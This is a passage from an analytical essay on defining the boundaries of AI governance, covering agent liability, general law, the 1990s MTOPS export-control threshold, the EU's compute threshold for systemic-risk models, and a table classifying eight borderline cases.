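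An agent with no money cannot compensate the patients. Kolt, another legal scholar in the review, also doubts that the rewards and penalties used on human agents would work on AI. A duty placed on the agent would therefore depend on developers building it to refuse illegal instructions, and somebody would have to make them do so. This is a good reason to keep applying rules to people and companies, but it leaves open which of them should be held responsible for the email. The developer trained the agent, the hospital gave it access to records and email, and the nurse gave it a vague instruction.

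The review lacks the evidence to settle the matter because nearly all of its 21 papers are conceptual or legal. Raji and Bashir point out that the discussion of principals and agents relies on common law, which leaves out the civil-law systems of most of Europe and Latin America. They also found only one dedicated framework for agents, Singapore's, so there was little practice to study.

### General law

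Much of the law that applies to AI does not mention it. Raji and Bashir cite European, Californian and Nigerian privacy laws, which apply when an AI tool handles personal data. Navaie, a computer scientist whose work they review, argues that such laws can deal with agents too, and has turned several of them into a toolkit for engineers. Raji and Bashir accept this as an interim measure, but worry that privacy laws concentrate on how organisations collect data, while agents also store and reuse it.

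The Council of Europe's AI convention offers a reason to count general law as AI governance. It lets states meet their duties through measures that apply to any technology, and the drafters cite discrimination and data-protection laws as examples. A country could therefore join the treaty and carry out part of it with a discrimination statute from the 1970s. If the treaty counts as AI governance, it would be odd to exclude that statute.

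But legislators wrote the statute without AI in mind, so it fails the test that works for chips. If every such law counts as AI governance, the field again has no boundary, which was the problem with Gasser's broad definition.

One way to draw the boundary is to include applications of general laws to AI but not the laws themselves. Negligence law would fall outside the field, but a judgment on whether a hospital may rely on an AI triage score would fall inside it, as would a regulator's guidance on the same question. Researchers can list such judgments and guidance and compare them across countries. The method misses some of the law's influence, such as when a vendor tests its tool more carefully for fear of a lawsuit that nobody brings. A lawyer advising the hospital would still need to consider all the law that applies.

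### What a definition of AI is for

Each of these boundaries also depends on how "AI" is defined. In his survey for the Institute for Law & AI, Maas gives three purposes a definition can serve.

People who build AI need a definition that sets out which methods and goals belong to their science. For software that ranks a hospital's emergency patients, it would cover the model and how the vendor trained it. People who study AI's effects need a definition that also covers its surroundings, including the nurses who read the score and the computing power, data and labour behind it, so chips and data centres clearly belong to the subject. People who regulate AI need something that an official can identify and that is closely connected to the harm. They might choose "software that ranks emergency patients", which would include a simple points formula that no computer scientist would call AI.

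Luccioni and LaCroix doubt that any definition can serve this last purpose for AI as a whole. They argue that "AI" refers at different times to methods, models, products, infrastructure and imagined future machines, which share no essence. They conclude that, if so, policy meant to govern "AI" will "systematically (and necessarily) fail".

That conclusion is too strong. Maas observes that people also disagree about the limits of "the environment" and "energy", and this has not made environmental or energy policy meaningless. The EU's AI Act also attaches most of its duties to categories narrower than AI, such as listed uses and general-purpose models. The argument is fair when applied to a rule that places the same duty on everything called AI.

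### The 195 MTOPS threshold

Even a narrow and precise term can fail, because lawmakers often regulate something they can identify in place of the danger they care about. Maas calls it "governance misspecification" when the two do not match, either because lawmakers misunderstood the technology or because it changed. For example, the Outer Space Treaty bans placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that the wording did not cover, because it would carry nuclear weapons through space without completing an orbit.

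Maas's example from computing is the US export threshold of the 1990s. The government wanted to keep computers that could help design or simulate weapons away from hostile states. It used a computer's speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), as a stand-in for that capability. Maas places the threshold under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among states on exports with military uses, but that agreement dates from 1996. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) explain in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* that the US Commerce Department had set the threshold at 195 MTOPS in 1992. The later figures also come from their history, and those from 1996 onwards are for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia.

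| Year | Sellers needed a licence above |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 (announced) |
| 2000 | 20,000, then 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

Maas counts six updates within a decade and the table lists seven, because the number depends on which buyers and announcements one includes. The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. By 2004, a new desktop computer reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least thirty times the original limit for a supercomputer.

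Raising the limit did not fix the measure, because buyers could link many cheaper machines, each below the limit, and get the power of a much faster one. GAO, the US government's auditor, examined the August 2000 limit of 28,000 amid doubts that the controls still worked. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the auditors found that officials had based their increases on which computers were already widely available, and had not worked out which military uses they needed to prevent. In December 2005, the Wassenaar states approved a different measure of computing power.

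The EU's threshold for general-purpose models with systemic risk, 10²⁵ operations, applies to the total computation used to train a model, whereas MTOPS measured how fast a machine could run. Like MTOPS, it is a proxy, in this case for dangerous capabilities, and the link between the two can drift in two directions.

As computing gets cheaper, more models exceed the threshold, including unremarkable ones. Epoch AI, which tracks AI development, had identified 33 such models by about mid-2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 103 to 306. Raising the threshold tenfold to 10²⁶, as some experts have proposed, would roughly halve the median forecast, to 81.

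Meanwhile, dangerous models may stay below the threshold. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less training. A model can also do better if it uses more computation on each answer, for example by making many attempts, and Ansari points out that the training thresholds don't count this computation. In his illustration, a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ operations of training may need only 10²⁴ if the model uses more computation per answer. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵, so the first model would be above it and the second below.

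The EU has some protection that the export rule lacked. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law, but it may not use this power well. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. By April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. When it does revise the threshold, it would be useful to ask, as GAO's auditors did, which dangers the new number is meant to catch.

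### Eight borderline cases

The table applies the five views of AI governance to eight borderline cases. The bias audit is done voluntarily by a hospital, and the union agreement is between that hospital and its nurses.

| Case | An organisation's own AI | Public and collective rules | Cooperation between states | Advanced AI | Justice and power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audit of a triage tool | Yes | Contested | No | Contested | Yes |
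| National export rule on AI chips | No | Yes | Contested | Yes | Yes |
| Research paper on alignment (making AI pursue the intended goals) | No | No | No | Contested | No |
| Union agreement on AI | Contested | Yes | No | Contested | Yes |
| Automated benefits decision | No | Contested | No | No | Yes |
| An army's rules for AI targeting | Yes | Yes | Contested | Yes | Yes |
| Agent built to refuse illegal orders | Yes | Contested | No | Contested | No |
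| Negligence law | No | Contested | No | Contested | Yes |

Under the organisational view, only the union agreement is contested. The nurses helped write it, so it comes partly from outside the hospital, as a law does. But managers signed it and must follow it when they run the tool, and most compliance staff would keep it in their files.

Gasser's definition requires regulation to be collective, so a check that one hospital adopts for itself, or a feature that one developer chooses to build into an agent, does not obviously qualify. Either would qualify if a professional standard or a law required it. An automated benefits decision applies a rule to one claimant and makes no rule about AI, although thousands of such decisions can settle what "unable to work" means. Negligence law fits Gasser's wording, but anyone comparing countries would do better to count it only after a court has applied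 it to AI.

A government can adopt a chip export rule or a set of targeting rules on its own. Such rules are cooperation between states only when governments coordinate them, as the Wassenaar states did for computer exports.

The view centred on advanced AI has the most contested entries. A bias audit and a union agreement both concern an ordinary tool, so under Dafoe's idea of scalable governance they would count only if they also helped govern far more capable systems. An agreement on when AI may replace staff is more likely to do so than an audit of one score. Dafoe separates technical safety from governance, which would exclude the alignment paper, but the paper might contain a test that regulators later adopt. The agent that refuses illegal orders is also a piece of engineering, but it raises a governance question when someone has to decide which country's laws it should obey. Negligence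 law could make developers pay for harm caused by skipping tests, but a court can act only after the injury, which would be too late for the most extreme risks.
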